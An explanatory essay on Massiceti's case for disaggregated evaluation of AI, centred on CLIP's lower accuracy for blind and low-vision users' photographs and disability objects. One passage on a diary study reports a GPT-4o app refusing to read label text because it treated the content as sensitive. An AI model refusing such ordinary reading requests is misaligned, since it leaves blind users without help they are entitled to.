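# Daniela Massiceti's argument for evaluating AI by the people it fails

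## What Massiceti argues, and how an average score can hide a failure

Daniela Massiceti is a machine-learning researcher who studies how well AI systems work for people unlike the average user, especially people who are blind or have low vision. They studied electrical and computer engineering at the University of Cape Town, then moved to Oxford for a master's in neuroscience and a doctorate in computer vision under Philip Torr. They then worked at Microsoft Research, first in Cambridge and from August 2022 in Sydney. Massiceti's website lists two workshops they co-organised, in 2023 and 2024, around VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took while asking for help with everyday visual tasks. In February 2026 they joined Canva, the design-software company, as a staff research scientist and research lead.

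Massiceti developed the argument while at Microsoft. In a Microsoft Research staff profile, Massiceti said their main interest was making sure AI works for people in the "tails" of the user distribution. In this statistical term, most users fall near the middle of a curve, and the tails hold the few whose needs, surroundings or ways of using a system differ a lot from everyone else's. The profile also mentions "ensuring the evaluation frameworks we use drive research meaningfully forward". In *Generative AI for Global Impact*, a Microsoft Research panel discussion from June 2024, Massiceti repeated the aim and added that the needs of marginalised communities "often differ a lot" from average ones. An early version of the argument appears in a 2021 conference talk, *Bucket of me*, in which Massiceti objected that AI systems sort people into coarse categories that millions of them do not fit.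 The remedy Massiceti proposed then was mostly to let users teach a model themselves.

One could boil this down to "judge AI by whom it fails, not by averages". That is a paraphrase, and it overshoots. In none of these statements does Massiceti reject averages outright, and the headline finding of their main study is itself an average. (The study tested 25 versions of CLIP, a widely reused model that OpenAI first released in 2021 and that scores how well an image and a text match.)

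In a 2025 position paper, *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities*, Johnson, Hamna and seven colleagues, including Massiceti, argue that the usual ways of building and checking metrics for image generators "break down" on the things that matter to small communities. Judging the images takes community knowledge, which is hard to collect in bulk. It is also hard to get a range of good and bad images to check a metric against. So the metric itself may be wrong for tail users, even before its scores are averaged.

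Massiceti's doubts about benchmarks are older than this. At Oxford, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, built a very simple model that answered questions about images without using the images. It nearly matched the best systems on one standard score, the average rank given to the correct answer among 100 candidates. Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), who had helped to create the test, defended it in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue" (Massiceti et al., 2018)*. They pointed out that the model did far worse on the other scores, ranking the correct answer first about 17% of the time, against about 42% for ordinary models. Massiceti's team replied that ranking candidates was a poor test, and Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed a replacement in *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue*. The dispute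 was about whether a benchmark measures its stated task, and did not concern any particular group of users.

### The argument in five steps

Massiceti's talks and co-authored papers do not set the argument out as a list of premises. Put together, they yield one.

1. **Tail users give models different images and different words.** In a short talk from June 2024, Massiceti, in *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models*, explained how this works for blind people. They own specialised objects, such as Braille keyboards. Their photographs are more likely to be blurred or to have something in the way. They also tend to describe things by touch, so a boot is "leather" where a sighted person might say "brown".
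2. **Training sets and benchmarks leave this material out.** Massiceti told the 2024 panel that the usual training datasets do not include data from disabled communities. On the testing side, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, note that popular benchmarks contain no guide canes or Braille displays. Even VizWiz-Classification, a test set of blind people's own photographs, has no such object among its 200 labels, which come from an older general-purpose benchmark, ImageNet.
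3. **A high average can therefore coexist with failure for these users.** This step is arithmetic.
4. **Widely shared models spread the failure.** Developers build many products on a few large models. Massiceti counted 75 million downloads of CLIP by June 2024, and told the panel that its weaknesses persist, and sometimes grow, in systems that contain it.
5. **So developers should test on tail users' own data, report those results separately, and let the users shape the tests.**

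The conclusion makes three demands, and the premises support some better than others. The first, testing models on blind people's own photographs, follows if those photographs differ from everyone else's. The second, reporting results separately for blind people, follows because an average can hide a failure. The third, letting users shape the tests, also requires that outsiders would not think of the right tests by themselves. Massiceti offered the panel an example in support of this. CLIP is worse at recognising an object when the description gives its material instead of its colour, and the team "only really knew to test for this" because its members had, between them, more than 20 years of work with blind and low-vision people. This single example is good evidence for the value of researchers who know a community well, but it doesn't quite show that the community must help write the tests.

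### What the arithmetic does

An aggregate score is one average result over a whole test set, with no breakdown by group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case of how such a score can hide a failure. Suppose a test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and a system gets every A item right and every B item wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, but it is useless to everyone in group B. Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a system works worse, or not at all, for a particular group.

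Real gaps are less stark, which makes them easier to miss. Write a for the accuracy on common items, b for the accuracy on tail items and p for the share of tail items in the test. The overall accuracy is then

A = (1 − p)a + pb

and the amount by which the tail items pull the average down is a − A = p(a − b).

The CLIP study supplies realistic values. Its authors ran a zero-shot classification task, in which a model names the object in an image without having received example images of the candidate objects for the task. On photographs that blind users took of an object by itself, with nothing else around it, accuracy was 58.9% for ordinary objects such as keys and 41.8% for what the authors call disability objects, those that assist blind or low-vision people. (Blind people took both sets of photographs, so this is a gap between kinds of object and not between kinds of people.) The difference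 is 17.1 percentage points. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that disability objects make up 1% of a test set:

A = 0.99 × 58.9 + 0.01 × 41.8 = 58.73

The gap of 17.1 points lowers the average by 0.17 points. If CLIP had failed on every disability object, the average would still be 58.3%. If a benchmark contains no such objects, p is zero and the score stays at 58.9% whatever the value of b.

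By the same formula, when p is 1%, closing the whole gap for disability objects adds 0.17 points to A. Raising accuracy on everything else from 58.9% to just under 59.1% adds the same amount. A developer with limited time who wants to climb a leaderboard will usually find the second improvement easier, and the published score won't show which one they chose.

### The case for the average

The aggregate score, A, has a reasonable defence. If p is the share of real use that involves disability objects, A is the chance that a randomly chosen use succeeds, so a higher A means the system helps more often. On this view, a shortfall that affects 1% of uses should lower the score only slightly, because it does little harm in total.

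The defence justifies an average weighted by use, which the popular image benchmarks do not compute. In a benchmark, p is whatever share of such items the test set happens to contain, and in those benchmarks that share is zero. Weighting by use is also unreliable for a tool that already works badly for some people, because they may well stop using it, and then their failures drop out of the count.

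Massiceti and colleagues give a different reply in the CLIP paper: blind and low-vision users are likely to be among the biggest beneficiaries of these models, often in situations where productivity or safety is at stake. If so, the number of correct answers does not measure total benefit, because some correct answers are worth much more than others. This seems right, but the claim about who benefits is a plausible assumption in the paper's introduction, and the study does not measure benefit. The argument also supports separate reporting less than one might expect. If every use involving a disability object counts as much as twenty ordinary ones, the gap in the example above lowers the weighted average by about 2.9 points instead of 0.17. That drop is visible, but the result is still a single number that depends on someone's choice of weight.

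Massiceti told the Microsoft Research panel that an estimated 1.3 billion people, around 16% of the world's population, live with some level of disability, so this "tail" includes many people. But it would be a mistake to use 16% as p in the formula, because the figure covers every kind of disability, and a model that misreads a photograph of a Braille display does not necessarily fail a deaf user.

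A better reason for separate reporting is that different people need different numbers. A company deciding which of two models to ship to the general public can use A, but a blind person deciding whether to rely on an app to find a cane needs b, and cannot work it out from A. The defence of the average is a reason to keep publishing A, but not a reason to leave b out.

### Splitting the score

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's results separately for each group of users or type of content. Barocas and colleagues point out that other fields do this too, and that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age. The most famous example in AI is Gender Shades, a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on women with darker skin than on women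 in general or on darker-skinned people in general, and follow-up work found that the companies had acted on the disparities. The method can therefore change products, but it can also go wrong in several ways, and most of the paper by Barocas and colleagues is about the choices that determine whether it does.

One choice in evaluation is how finely to divide the data. Gender Shades needed groups defined by both skin tone and gender, because a split on either one alone would have understated the problem. The same difficulty arises with data from blind users. ORBIT, the dataset behind the figures of 58.9% for ordinary objects and 41.8% for disability objects, came entirely from blind and low-vision people, yet only 55 of its 486 objects are disability objects. If every object counted equally, the average for all of ORBIT would be about 57%, less than two points below the figure for ordinary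 objects, so a developer could report a separate score for blind users and still miss most of the gap.

Scoring smaller groups separately requires more data. In a test set of 10,000 independent images, 100 of them showing disability objects, with the accuracies used above, chance alone (one standard error) moves the overall score by about half a point, nearly three times the 0.17 points that the gap takes off it. Scored separately, the 100 images have a standard error of about 5 points, so a 17-point gap is easy to detect. With only 1,000 images, ten of them showing disability objects, the standard error on those ten is about 16 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. Barocas and colleagues therefore advise that an evaluation meant to settle whether a disparity exists should have roughly balanced groups, with enough data on each. They concede that this is hard when the groups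 are many or rare. Tail users are rare more or less by definition, so this difficulty applies to them.

A gap between two groups may also have a cause other than the one the labels suggest. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems, the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. The institute cautioned that the paired photographs might have been taken further apart in time for some groups than for others. Researchers can hold such factors constant, but a test that uses only well-lit photographs won't show that a system performs badly in poor light, and poor light is one of the things that sets blind people's photographs apart. Researchers can instead record lighting, blur and other factors for every image and separate their effects statistically, but this takes more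 labelling and more data. Barocas and colleagues think that most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory for this reason, in that they identify disparities worth investigating but do not prove what causes them.

Scoring a model on stored photographs is cheap, and outsiders can do it without the developer's help. But it leaves out the person holding the phone, who may take a second picture or ignore an answer that makes no sense. Testing an app where people ordinarily use it captures these responses, but it costs more and usually requires the developer's cooperation.

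The last difficulty, which has no technical fix, is that reporting results by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. Guessing from appearances is unreliable, and many people find it offensive. Asking people is better, but a dataset that records group membership can itself cause harm. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want anyone to evaluate how a system treats their group, whatever the evaluation might uncover, and they leave open who should decide.

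## What the CLIP study found for blind and low-vision users

The main evidence behind Massiceti's argument is the CLIP study, which she and her colleagues finished in 2023. They took their test images from two collections that blind and low-vision people had contributed to through assistive apps. VizWiz-Classification holds 8,900 photographs, and ORBIT holds 3,822 phone videos that 67 people made of objects they use. For comparison, the team used MS-COCO and Open Images, two standard benchmarks whose pictures come from Flickr. CLIP is now an old model, and most of the apps that blind people use have switched to newer ones.

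### How the test worked

CLIP has two halves. One converts an image into a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. During training, the developers adjust both halves until an image and its caption give similar lists. To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes candidate labels, converts them and the photograph into lists, and measures how closely each label's list points in the same direction as the photograph's (their cosine similarity). The label with the highest similarity is the answer, even if every candidate fits badly. CLIP's chance of being right depends on how many candidates there are and how alike they are.

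Raw scores on different datasets are hard to compare because the datasets have different numbers of object types. MS-COCO has 80 and Open Images has about 20,600, so a random guess is far more likely to be right on MS-COCO. The team therefore drew many small tasks from each dataset, always with the same number of candidate labels and the same number of test images per label, so that a model guessing at random would score the same on every dataset. Each dataset supplied between 80,000 and 100,000 test images.

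CLIP is a design that several groups have trained, at different sizes and on different data. The team tested 25 variants because a failure in one might be a quirk of that version. Every variant was less accurate on blind users' images than on web images, by an average of 15.0 percentage points. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points.

The 15-point figure probably overstates the gap in the versions people used. The variant with the 6.7-point gap was the largest in the study and was trained on about two billion captioned images, while the one with the 22.8-point gap was a small model trained on 14 million. Eight of the 25 variants were trained on fewer than 100 million images, and few developers would choose those for a product.

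### Objects

For each of ORBIT's 55 disability objects, the team built pairs of tasks with 20 candidate labels. One task in each pair used pictures of the disability object, and the other used pictures of a randomly chosen ordinary object. The wrong labels were always ordinary objects. All 25 CLIP variants classified 27,500 frames of disability objects and 27,500 of ordinary objects.

| Object in the picture | Accuracy, object by itself | Accuracy, object in clutter |
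|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability object | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Object that only blind or low-vision people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

Clutter lowered the score for ordinary objects by 8 points and the score for disability objects by 16, which widened the gap from 17.1 points to 25.1. The paper's text puts the gap in clean scenes at 21.1 points, but that is the mean of the two settings, and its table supports 17.1. Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators had the lowest scores. In the 2024 talk, Massiceti said that CLIP recognises disability objects "up to 28 percentage points" less accurately than common ones. That maximum matches the gap for objects that only blind and low-vision people use, when they appear in clutter.

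The labels are a weak point of this test. The team used ORBIT's raw labels, so one talking-book player was labelled "victor reader stream", a product name that doesn't describe its appearance, and one Braille display "my braille displat". Ordinary objects had misspelt labels too ("tred mill"), but specialist product names are probably harder to match. When the team replaced the labels with descriptions written by GPT-4, the gap fell to between 7 and 9 points in clean scenes but stayed at 15 or more in clutter. Some of the original gap therefore came from CLIP failing to match names to objects, which would still be a problem for a blind person who asks an app to find their Victor Reader Stream.

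### Photographs

The team used logistic regression to separate the effects of flaws that often occur together, such as blur and bad light. For each image, they used the flaws annotators had marked and whether CLIP gave the right answer. The regression estimated how much the probability of a right answer changed when one flaw was present and the other recorded factors stayed the same.

| Flaw | ORBIT: points lost | ORBIT: share of images | VizWiz: points lost | VizWiz: share of images |
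|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11 | 33% | 1 | 38% |
| Odd viewpoint (rotation) | 9 | 16% | 8 | 17% |
| Occlusion (something in the way) | 9 | 13% | 14 | 2% |
| Bad lighting | 23 | 4% | 8 | 9% |

The losses add up when an image has several flaws. The 23-point loss for lighting matches the figure in Massiceti's talk, where CLIP was "up to 23 percentage points" more sensitive to flawed images. But bad lighting is rare in ORBIT. When each flaw's loss is multiplied by the share of images that have it, lighting reduces overall accuracy there by about 1 point and blur by nearly 4. All four flaws together reduce accuracy by roughly 7 points on ORBIT and 3 on VizWiz-Classification. The results for blur differ greatly between the two datasets, which suggests that none of these numbers would be a reliable estimate for a third.

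Bad framing lowered CLIP's accuracy on VizWiz-Classification, as expected, but raised it on ORBIT. The team convincingly attributes the ORBIT result to the filming instructions. Contributors held the phone close to the object and then drew back, so the badly framed pictures were also the close-ups, which are easier to recognise. The result also shows a limit of the method, because regression can separate only the effects of recorded factors, and nobody had recorded distance.

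The flaws generally did not reduce accuracy more for disability objects than for ordinary ones. Occlusion, for example, lowered accuracy by 9 points for ordinary objects and 7 points for objects used only by blind people, though the 7-point drop was proportionally larger because accuracy for those objects started 29 points lower. Overexposure was the one exception, but the evidence is thin because only 205 of the disability-object frames had any lighting fault.

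### Words

The test of material words came out of the team's long work with blind people. Three annotators described each of 208 ORBIT objects by colour and material, in labels such as "yellow mug" and "plastic cup". CLIP was on average 7.1 points more accurate with the colour labels than with the material labels across the model's variants. The "up to 12" in Massiceti's talk is again a maximum.

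Some of the 7.1 points may well arise because colour is more useful than material for telling objects apart. Many things in a kitchen are plastic, so "plastic" does little to pick one out. This doesn't explain why, in both clean and cluttered scenes, adding a correct material word made the match between label and picture slightly worse than using the object's name alone. A merely uninformative word should have made little difference. The annotators chose the words, so the result is about material words in general. The team did not test blind users' own descriptions.

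### Other explanations for the gap

Sighted people did not photograph the same objects, so the 15-point gap is between collections that differ in their objects, their labels and how they were made, as well as in who held the camera. Giving every task the same number of labels removes only one of these differences. ORBIT's labels are still much harder to tell apart than MS-COCO's 80 object types. ORBIT has separate labels for "airpods", "my airpods" and "apple airpods", and a random draw could put two of them in one task, where even a person could not choose between them.

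The paired tasks avoid most of this. Blind and low-vision people made all the videos, with the same instructions, and the team drew the wrong answer options from different groups of objects so that the model did not have to choose between near-duplicates. The finding on disability objects is therefore the most secure in the paper, though its error margins are too narrow. The paper gives them as plus or minus 0.1 points, which treats every classified frame as independent evidence, even though thousands of frames show the same 55 objects. If accuracy varied from object to object with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for 55 objects would be about 4 points. A gap of 17 or 25 points would still hold, but the decimal places would mean very little.

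Massiceti and colleagues call their zero-shot test a worst-case estimate of how CLIP would serve an assistive app "out-of-the-box". An app maker can try to improve on that by adding example pictures or prompting the user to hold the phone differently. But CLIP only had to pick from 20 labels in the test. Most users want an object named without a list, which is harder, so real use could be worse in that respect.

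### Newer models

Current apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI rely on multimodal language models, which answer in sentences and take follow-up questions. These models do very well on a clear photograph from a blind user, but much worse when the photograph is flawed or the user needs the exact wording on a packet.

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) report the closest retest of the image-quality result. They asked four models to describe 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. They counted an answer as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, because someone choosing between tins of beans needs all three.

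| Model | No flaws | One or more flaws | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Blind people took all the photographs, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between web images and blind users' images. GPT-4.1 almost never failed on good pictures but failed on a quarter of the flawed ones, which most sighted crowdworkers had been able to caption. Garg and colleagues left out pictures with only mild flaws, so the table compares two extremes, and the average blind user's photograph would fall somewhere in between. Accuracy fell far more for the open models, Llama and Molmo. People can run those on their own machines without sending private pictures to a company, so a blind user who puts privacy first currently has to accept lower accuracy.

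Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI description tools, and about two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part. One respondent's app identified a tin of pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. If the app had mistaken peaches for pears instead, he could have ended up in hospital.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people each used an app running on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. About 92% of the app's first descriptions contained no false statement. In the same group's earlier study, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions got the top mark for accuracy. The marking schemes differed, and the newer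 app gave one-sentence descriptions, which leave less room for error, but an improvement that large is surely real.

The app did worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 549 that the photograph could answer, and 22.2% of the replies were wrong or partly wrong. For questions about text, 34.6% were wrong or partly wrong, and the app refused or failed to read the text in another 17.9% of cases, often because the model treated the content as sensitive. Many of the errors were small and hard to notice, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. *TouchScribe* (2026), which tested a prototype that describes objects as people handle them, found a similar gap for GPT-4o, with 93% of its detailed descriptions correct but only 68% of its readings of the text on objects.

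The newer evidence on disability objects is more limited. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reports that Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, recognised 52.2% of general objects in videos but only 25.3% of assistive ones, a gap about as wide as CLIP's in cluttered scenes. Most of the models it tested also could not read Braille. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (November 2026), a survey of navigation aids, still listed white canes, tactile paths and Braille among the things general multimodal models handle poorly, but it cites one earlier evaluation for this and adds no new test. It is not known whether the best current models still have this gap.

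Video is even harder for AI models. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 hours of first-person video, 94% of it from visually impaired people. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 28.8 out of 100. It scored 62.9 on answering questions and 51.7 on step-by-step guidance, but 21.9 on giving unprompted warnings and only 8.7 on the subset of warnings about pedestrian traffic lights. Sometimes a model interpreted the scene correctly but didn't account for the user's blindness, telling a blind person who wanted help finding an object to "pick it up". These scores have no sighted comparison group, and GPT-5 itself graded the question answering and step-by-step guidance. They also come from a 2025 model, so they are a poor guide to the newest systems. The low score for warnings is still a good example of a failure that a question-answering benchmark would miss.

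Test scores don't show which users an AI's mistakes hurt. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on a survey of US adults with and without disabilities, and describes AI as both a useful accessibility tool and a source of new inequities. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed answers from the 622 respondents who used AI to describe images or read text. Among blind and low-vision users, 21% said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One person asked how to use a tube of ointment and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day.

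Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people cannot check a description by looking, and that they use these tools for riskier things, such as medicine labels and tax forms. Frequency of use probably matters too, since 51% of blind and low-vision users relied on the tools every day, against 9% of sighted users, and daily use gives people more chances to encounter a bad error. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also counts only mistakes that people discovered, and a blind person who acts on a wrong but plausible description may never find out.

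## Why Massiceti blames the training data, and what might repair the model

CLIP learns the names of things from captioned pictures that developers collect from the web. In the June 2024 talk, Massiceti said that CLIP's failures for blind users "stem from the fact that disability content is significantly underrepresented" in those pictures. In the paper behind the talk, Massiceti and colleagues attribute the failures only "in part" to the difference between web data and blind users' data. Their main evidence is a count of words in captions.

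### Counting the captions

The team searched three public training sets of captioned images: LAION-400M (about 400 million images), LAION-2B (about 2.3 billion) and DataComp-1B (about 1.4 billion). Software first extracted every noun phrase that named a physical object, such as "green park bench". Annotators grouped the objects in ORBIT by kind, such as guide canes. They listed two synonyms for each kind of ordinary object and 5 to 16 for each kind of disability object, because early searches had found so few disability objects. The team then counted the phrases that contained each synonym and divided by the number of synonyms, so that a longer list would not by itself produce a higher score.

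For DataComp-1B the sum is:

- ordinary objects: 1,126,356 mentions ÷ 312 synonyms = 3,610 per synonym
- disability objects: 48,672 mentions ÷ 222 synonyms = 219 per synonym
- ratio: 3,610 ÷ 219 = about 16.5

The two LAION sets gave similar ratios. By the same method, colour words appeared about four times as often as material words, which fits CLIP's trouble with objects described by their material.

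The ratio of 16.5, or "16 to 17 times", is a poor number to quote as a measurement because it depends heavily on how the objects are grouped and counted. One group, "glasses", supplies 46,259 of the 48,672 disability mentions, and its synonyms include "glass" and "frame", so it probably included many wine glasses and picture frames. Without that group the ratio is around 300. But dividing by the number of synonyms inflates the ratio, because the disability lists contain phrases that hardly anyone writes, such as "speech-enabled labelling pen", which lower the average. Dividing by kinds of object instead, 110 ordinary and 13 disability, gives a ratio of 2.7 with the glasses and about 50 without them. Disability objects are rarer by every method, and some are hardly mentioned at all, with 50 mentions of guide canes and 6 of Braille readers, against 375 of tambourines.

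It's also unclear what the team counted. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, which would be about 13 million captions in LAION-400M, but the CLIP study's count for "black" in that set is 87,366. The team most likely counted distinct phrases, so that "black dog" counted once no matter how many captions contained it. If so, the counts measure the variety of phrases, and the number of pictures could be quite different.

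Captions also leave things out. A photograph of someone with a guide cane may be captioned "man crossing the road", and the search would miss the cane. The team searched captions because analysing billions of images would have taken far more computing.

Even perfect counts would show only that rarity and low accuracy are correlated, and among the disability objects the pattern is not very consistent. A Braille display and dog poo were among the five that CLIP recognised best, though their groups had only 6 and 9 mentions in DataComp-1B. Perhaps the words "braille" and "dog" helped. A dictaphone was among the five worst, though its group had 168 mentions. Some ordinary objects are just as rare in the captions, such as phone chargers, with 17 mentions. Checking whether CLIP also fails on those would be a good test of the explanation, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

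Other research makes the explanation more believable. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found another correlation: a model's accuracy on a concept rises in equal steps only when the number of training examples multiplies, and accuracy was lowest on concepts with no examples. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It trained a CLIP-style model on LAION-400M but showed it rare concepts more often. That model beat one that had seen twice as many samples on the rare classes of ImageNet, and lost almost no accuracy on the common ones. So changing the mix of training data does change accuracy on rare things. This is probably true of guide canes too, though neither paper tested them.

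### Would more data be enough?

Developers keep collecting more of the web, including rare objects, but this may not close the accuracy gap. In the CLIP study, more training data raised accuracy on both kinds of object but left the gap between them roughly constant. Larger versions of CLIP narrowed the overall 15-point gap but did not close it.

A constant gap is what the relationship between frequency and accuracy predicts. Suppose accuracy on an object is a + b log₁₀(n), where n is the number of training examples, and suppose disability objects have r times fewer examples than ordinary ones. Then the gap is

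[a + b log₁₀(n)] − [a + b log₁₀(n/r)] = b log₁₀(r)

and n has dropped out. Collecting ten times as much of the same web multiplies both counts by ten and raises both accuracies by b. To shrink the gap, someone has to reduce r, which means collecting disability objects on purpose. (Eventually accuracy on ordinary objects gets close to 100% and the others catch up, but CLIP was nowhere near that.)

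The regression results in the paper's appendix show slightly more benefit from scale. As the LAION training set grew from 80 million to 2 billion images, the estimated penalty for an object that only blind people use fell from 34 to 25 points in one small CLIP design and from 36 to 27 in another. In a larger design, it rose from 24 to 26. "Roughly constant" is a fair summary of all 25 variants, but it leaves out some improvement in the small ones.

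The largest test of the objection comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image–text pairs, using the same amount of computing for each. Going from 10 to 100 billion barely helped on standard benchmarks, and the largest model's error on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 points. But one model's accuracy at guessing where a photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Results also improved for rare languages such as Telugu.

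This gives some support to the view that scale will fix failures on rare cases. However, the largest model improved by only 1.2 points on the task most like the CLIP study's, naming household items from homes around the world without example images. As a cheaper remedy, the team also raised the share of seven rare languages, some of which made up as little as 0.001% of the data, to 1% each. Performance in those languages improved a lot and performance in common languages fell slightly. None of the tests covered disability, but the results support Massiceti's case for separate reporting, because anyone looking only at the standard benchmarks would have concluded that the extra 90 billion examples did almost nothing.

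Scale also can't supply what people never write down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* makes this argument about concepts that captions usually omit, such as whether a picture shows the moments before a game or before an exam. To a lesser degree, captions may also leave out materials, since a caption for a pair of shoes is more likely to mention that they are black than that they are leather.

### Filters that use CLIP

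Developers filter the data they collect before training on it. For the LAION sets and DataComp-1B, they used OpenAI's original CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption, and threw away the pairs with low scores. Newer models trained on these sets therefore learn from pairs that an older model scored highly. The captions are mostly alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images, in principle so that screen readers can read them aloud to blind people.

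In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated the filtering on 12.8 million pairs, keeping the best-scoring 30% as DataComp's makers had done. The filter dropped captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words. In a sample of pictures showing one face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. The team calls this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more of what was already scarce. Wang and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP improved the finished models' results on standard Western benchmarks but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity.

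The same thing could happen to disability objects. If CLIP doesn't recognise a liquid level indicator, it will give a low score to an image of one with a correct caption, the filter will discard the pair, and the next model will be trained on even fewer examples. But Hong and colleagues did not include disability among the identity words they searched for. The CLIP study includes three pairs of models trained with and without this filter, and their results don't settle the question. The penalty for objects that only blind people use was larger with the filter in two pairs (20 points against 12, and 58 against 42) and slightly smaller in the third (32 against 35).

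### Models built on CLIP

To check whether CLIP's weaknesses carry over to models built on it, the team tested three such models on 20 ORBIT objects. They chose the five objects of each type that CLIP recognised best and the five it recognised worst.

DALL-E 2, an image generator, gave the clearest result. The team asked for each object with two prompts and judged four images per prompt. The model drew the requested object in 74 of 80 images for ordinary objects, but in 18 of 80 for disability objects. When asked for a guide cane, it drew walking sticks, and when asked for the Victor Reader Stream, a talking-book player, it drew books or rivers.

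OWL-ViT draws a box around a named object in a photograph. It found 6 of the 10 ordinary objects in all nine test pictures, but only 3 of the 10 disability objects. With samples this small, a difference that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The confidence scores are stronger evidence, since even correct boxes scored about five times lower for disability objects. The third model, CLIPSeg, marks which pixels belong to an object and was about half as confident on disability objects.

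All three models date from 2022, and developers now use newer ones. The ten disability objects include two guide canes and two liquid level indicators, so they cover fewer than ten kinds of object. The tests also can't show that the failures came from CLIP. DALL-E 2 learned to draw from its own set of captioned pictures, and if those contained few guide canes, it would have struggled anyway. CLIPSeg is the best evidence that models inherit CLIP's failures, because its makers left CLIP's two halves unchanged and trained only a small part on top. The source of the failures hardly matters to a blind user, but developers need to know it to judge whether fixing CLIP would be enough.

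### Repair from a few examples

Retraining a large model is expensive, so the team tried few-shot learning, which adapts a model to a new object from a few examples. CLIP converts five pictures of an object into lists of numbers, and the average of those lists becomes the object's prototype. To identify the object in a new picture, CLIP converts the picture in the same way and picks the object with the nearest prototype.

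| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object, by itself | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Disability object, by itself | 41.8% | 86.2% |
| **Gap** | **17.1 points** | **2.1 points** |
| Ordinary object, in clutter | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Disability object, in clutter | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| **Gap** | **25.1 points** | **14.6 points** |

The method never uses the object's name, and with it the gap nearly disappears in clean scenes. So the half of CLIP that handles images could already tell a Braille display from a mug, but it mostly lacked the link between the picture and the words. A shortage of captioned examples could explain this, as could the awkward labels in ORBIT, which this method doesn't use.

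The gap in cluttered scenes is harder to explain. Accuracy on disability objects more than doubled there, but the gap stayed near 15 points even with 40 examples per object. How well the repair worked also depended on the original training. In clean scenes, versions of CLIP trained on fewer than 100 million images kept a gap nine or ten times as large as that of versions trained on a billion or more. Scale does help here, because it makes the later repair more effective.

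Massiceti gave the Microsoft Research panel a less encouraging example. The team had shown Stable Diffusion, another image generator, ten pictures of an odd-looking cat statue, and it learned to draw the statue realistically. The same method failed with ten pictures of a guide cane. Massiceti thinks current methods adapt a model well to things that resemble its training data and badly to things that don't. This is one anecdote about two objects, and a thin, plain stick may be harder to draw than a cat. If Massiceti is right, though, adapting a model with a few pictures works least well for the objects missing from its training data, which are the ones that most need it.

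### Find My Things

Users can also supply the examples. Find My Things is a recogniser that blind and low-vision people teach to find their own belongings, and according to Massiceti's website it became part of Seeing AI in April 2024. *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023), which Massiceti co-wrote, describes how it works.

To teach the app to recognise an object, the user touches the object with the phone, then slowly pulls the phone back towards their shoulder while the camera records. They do this four times, turning the object and moving it between a table, a chair and the floor. The app picks 20 frames from each video and averages them into a prototype, much as in the CLIP experiment. This takes the app 3 seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. Later, the user chooses the object from a list and sweeps the phone around the room.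 The app compares parts of each camera frame with the prototype, and when it finds a match within about 4 metres, it guides the user to the object with sounds and vibration.

The app uses a small model instead of CLIP, which was about 5 points more accurate in the team's tests but far too slow on a phone. On a Microsoft Research podcast in September 2024, Massiceti recalled that some of the largest models drained the battery in a couple of minutes.

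The team also found that average accuracy was higher when the teaching frames were flawed, presumably because the pictures people take when searching have the same flaws. It was 90.5% when every teaching frame was perfect and 97.0% when 80% of the frames were both blurred and badly framed. This is useful for blind users, who would otherwise have to worry about taking good photographs.

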